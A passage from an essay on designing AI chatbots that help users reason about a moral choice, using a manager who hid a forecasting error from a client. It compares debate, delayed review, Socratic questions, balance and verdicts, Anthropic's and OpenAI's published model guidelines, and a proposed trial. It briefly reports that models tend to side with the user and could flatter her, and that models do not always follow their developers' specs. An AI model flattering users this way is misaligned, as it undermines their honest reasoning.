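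Debate did not fully prevent entrenchment. Among mainstream judges who stayed wrong, confidence rose by about 10 points after a debate, compared with 20 after the single adviser. Debate also corrected 33% of the mistakes that people had been most confident about, compared with 50% or more of the others.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports the general finding for people, and its title also gives a reason not to test such tools only on simulated users. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, simulated judges were more accurate after debate than human judges. All the claims in that experiment had answers in the scientific literature. Two debaters could help the manager find out whether consultants usually report corrected errors, but if they argued about loyalty and candour, the better position might not be easier to defend.

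### Returning to the question later

A tool could also ask the user to reconsider a case after a week or so, when she remembers less of what she said. It would describe the case neutrally, present the best objection first, and ask for a fresh judgement without showing her the old one. It would then show her the two judgements side by side.

The case for this rests on two separate findings. Moral judgements often shift within a week without any new argument, and people tend to forget the information behind an opinion. The tool could therefore list the facts the manager relied on, beginning with "the client did not use the figure", and ask whether she has checked them. If the client mentions the cheaper bid in spring, the manager would have a record of how much her conclusion depended on the client not having used the figure.

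The review might also include a prompt for her to explain why someone in her position would have been right to tell the client. Babcock and colleagues cite Craig Anderson, one of the psychologists behind the firefighter experiments, who found that discredited beliefs persisted less when people had explained how the opposite could be true.

The review is difficult to time because after a day she may still want to defend what she wrote, and after a month she may also have defended it to her director. A changed answer could also be ordinary fluctuation, so the tool should not present the second judgement as the correct one. Many users would never come back, and the most confident have the least reason to. No study described here has tested this kind of delayed review.

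### Questions, balance or a verdict

The effect of Socratic questioning depends on what the chatbot asks, although it looks like the safest of the usual styles because the user does the thinking. Asking the manager "Why did it feel right to protect your colleague?" prompts her to look for support, while asking "What would the client say he was owed?" prompts her to look for something she has left out. Both are open questions that would pass a checklist covering only whether the chatbot avoided giving opinions. Questions also cannot supply facts she does not have.

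An AI advisor could present both sides of a moral question. But people judge the two sides differently, and may come away feeling that they have considered everything. In the policy experiments by Stanley and colleagues, most people who read both sides kept their position and, on average, became slightly more confident in it, though the reading may not have caused the increase. To address the problems with personalised advisors, Leuenberger similarly prefers a generalist advisor that exposes users to competing views.

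A direct verdict carries the greatest risk of deference, because people followed recommendations about as readily without reasons as with them. It can still be the right response. If the manager had forged her colleague's signature, a chatbot that replied with a question about her values would be withholding something she needed to hear. A verdict against the user also does more to interrupt self-justification than a list of arguments in which she can find her own side. For a question like hers, a chatbot could sensibly ask about the facts, then show both sides, and give an opinion only if she asks for one, along with the premise that would change it. This order is a judgement based on separate experiments, none of which compared the three styles on the same moral question and then tested how well users responded to a correction.

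### What developers ask of their models

General chatbots will handle most of these conversations, so their developers' rules matter more than any prototype. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be even-handed on contested political and social questions. It should give balanced information, make the best case for most views if asked, and generally not volunteer its own opinion on divisive issues such as abortion. This reticence applies when reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. It should also avoid flattery and protect users' ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

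In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Models should serve people's values within limits that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of those values.

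Neither approach settles the manager's case. Rules about balance on divisive public issues do not obviously apply to a private question about one client, so a model following Anthropic's approach would have to rely mainly on the rules about honesty and flattery. Under OpenAI's approach, a model has to infer what she values. She asks for reassurance, but she also cares about being an honest consultant, and a model that gave more weight to the request could flatter her while staying consistent with its reading of her values. Both documents describe how the companies want models to behave, and models do not always comply.

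### The features compared

| Feature | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts before verdict | Indirect: people seldom leave a stated choice | Slow; users may go elsewhere |
| Verdict hidden from the model | Indirect: models often side with whoever is writing | Loses useful context; the account is still one-sided |
| Initial confidence recorded | Untested as a remedy | May commit the user to a position |
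| Considering the opposite | Reduced bias more than appeals to fairness | Takes effort; little evidence on people's own conduct |
| Listing weaknesses | Removed bias in predicting an award, but not in judging fairness | Long lists might backfire |
| Broader answers | Changed beliefs about ageing with no loss of rated usefulness | Can create false balance |
| Opponent fixed in advance | Untested | Entrenchment; playing to win; distress |
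| Debate between AIs | Raised accuracy on COVID-19 claims from 63% to 70% | Mostly protected right answers; facts only |
| Delayed review | Indirect: judgements shift within a week | Many users will not return |

I would build the first two features into a tool before the others, because they are easy to add and address errors that a user could find by making a phone call. The features in the middle of the table have the strongest experimental results, but those experiments mostly measured predictions and factual beliefs.

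### A trial that would test a tool

A good trial would measure whether people can still change their minds when they should. It could compare designs by building on the belief perseverance test proposed earlier, with a planted error and a later correction.

Participants would read a file about a consultant in the manager's position. One statement in it would be false: that the client deleted the forecast without reading it. They would say whether the consultant was right to keep quiet and how certain they were. The researchers would then assign them at random to one of four arms:

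- an unrelated task, with no AI and no further thought about the case
- twenty minutes of writing about the case alone
- twenty minutes with an ordinary chatbot
- twenty minutes with the same chatbot, redesigned to include the features under test

Both chatbot arms would use the same underlying model, so any difference between them would come from the design. The writing arm would show how much of the chatbots' effect comes from spending time on the question. Everyone would answer again straight afterwards and three weeks later. They would then answer once more after learning that the client had in fact read the forecast and used it to turn down a cheaper supplier.

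Another group would read the accurate file from the start and give its judgement at three weeks. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of this group approve of the consultant's silence, while 55% of the ordinary chatbot's users still approve after the correction. The false statement has then left an excess of 25 points. If 45% of the redesigned tool's users approve, the redesign has cut the excess to 15. Detecting the difference between 55% and 45% would take about 390 people in each of the two arms (with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold). If a quarter dropped out over three weeks, the researchers would need to start with about 520 in each. They should also report how many left each arm, because a tool that caused its most stubborn users to quit would look more effective than it is.

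A tool could do well in this trial without helping anyone to reason. It might push everyone towards disclosure, so half the participants should instead read a file which falsely states that the client relied on the figure, and later learn that he had deleted it unread. A tool might also make people so unsure that they change their minds after any correction. To check for this, the researchers could first send some participants a trivial correction, such as a change to the forecast's page count. Good reasoners should ignore it and respond to the later correction about the client.

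These participants would be judging a stranger, so they would have less to defend than the manager does. A second version could have them judge their own conduct. Before talking to the AI, each would prepare a paid forecast for another participant, discover a mistake in it after sending it, and choose whether to tell that person. Those who kept quiet would learn from the later correction what their silence had cost the other person, and the researchers could then offer them a chance to compensate that person with their own money.
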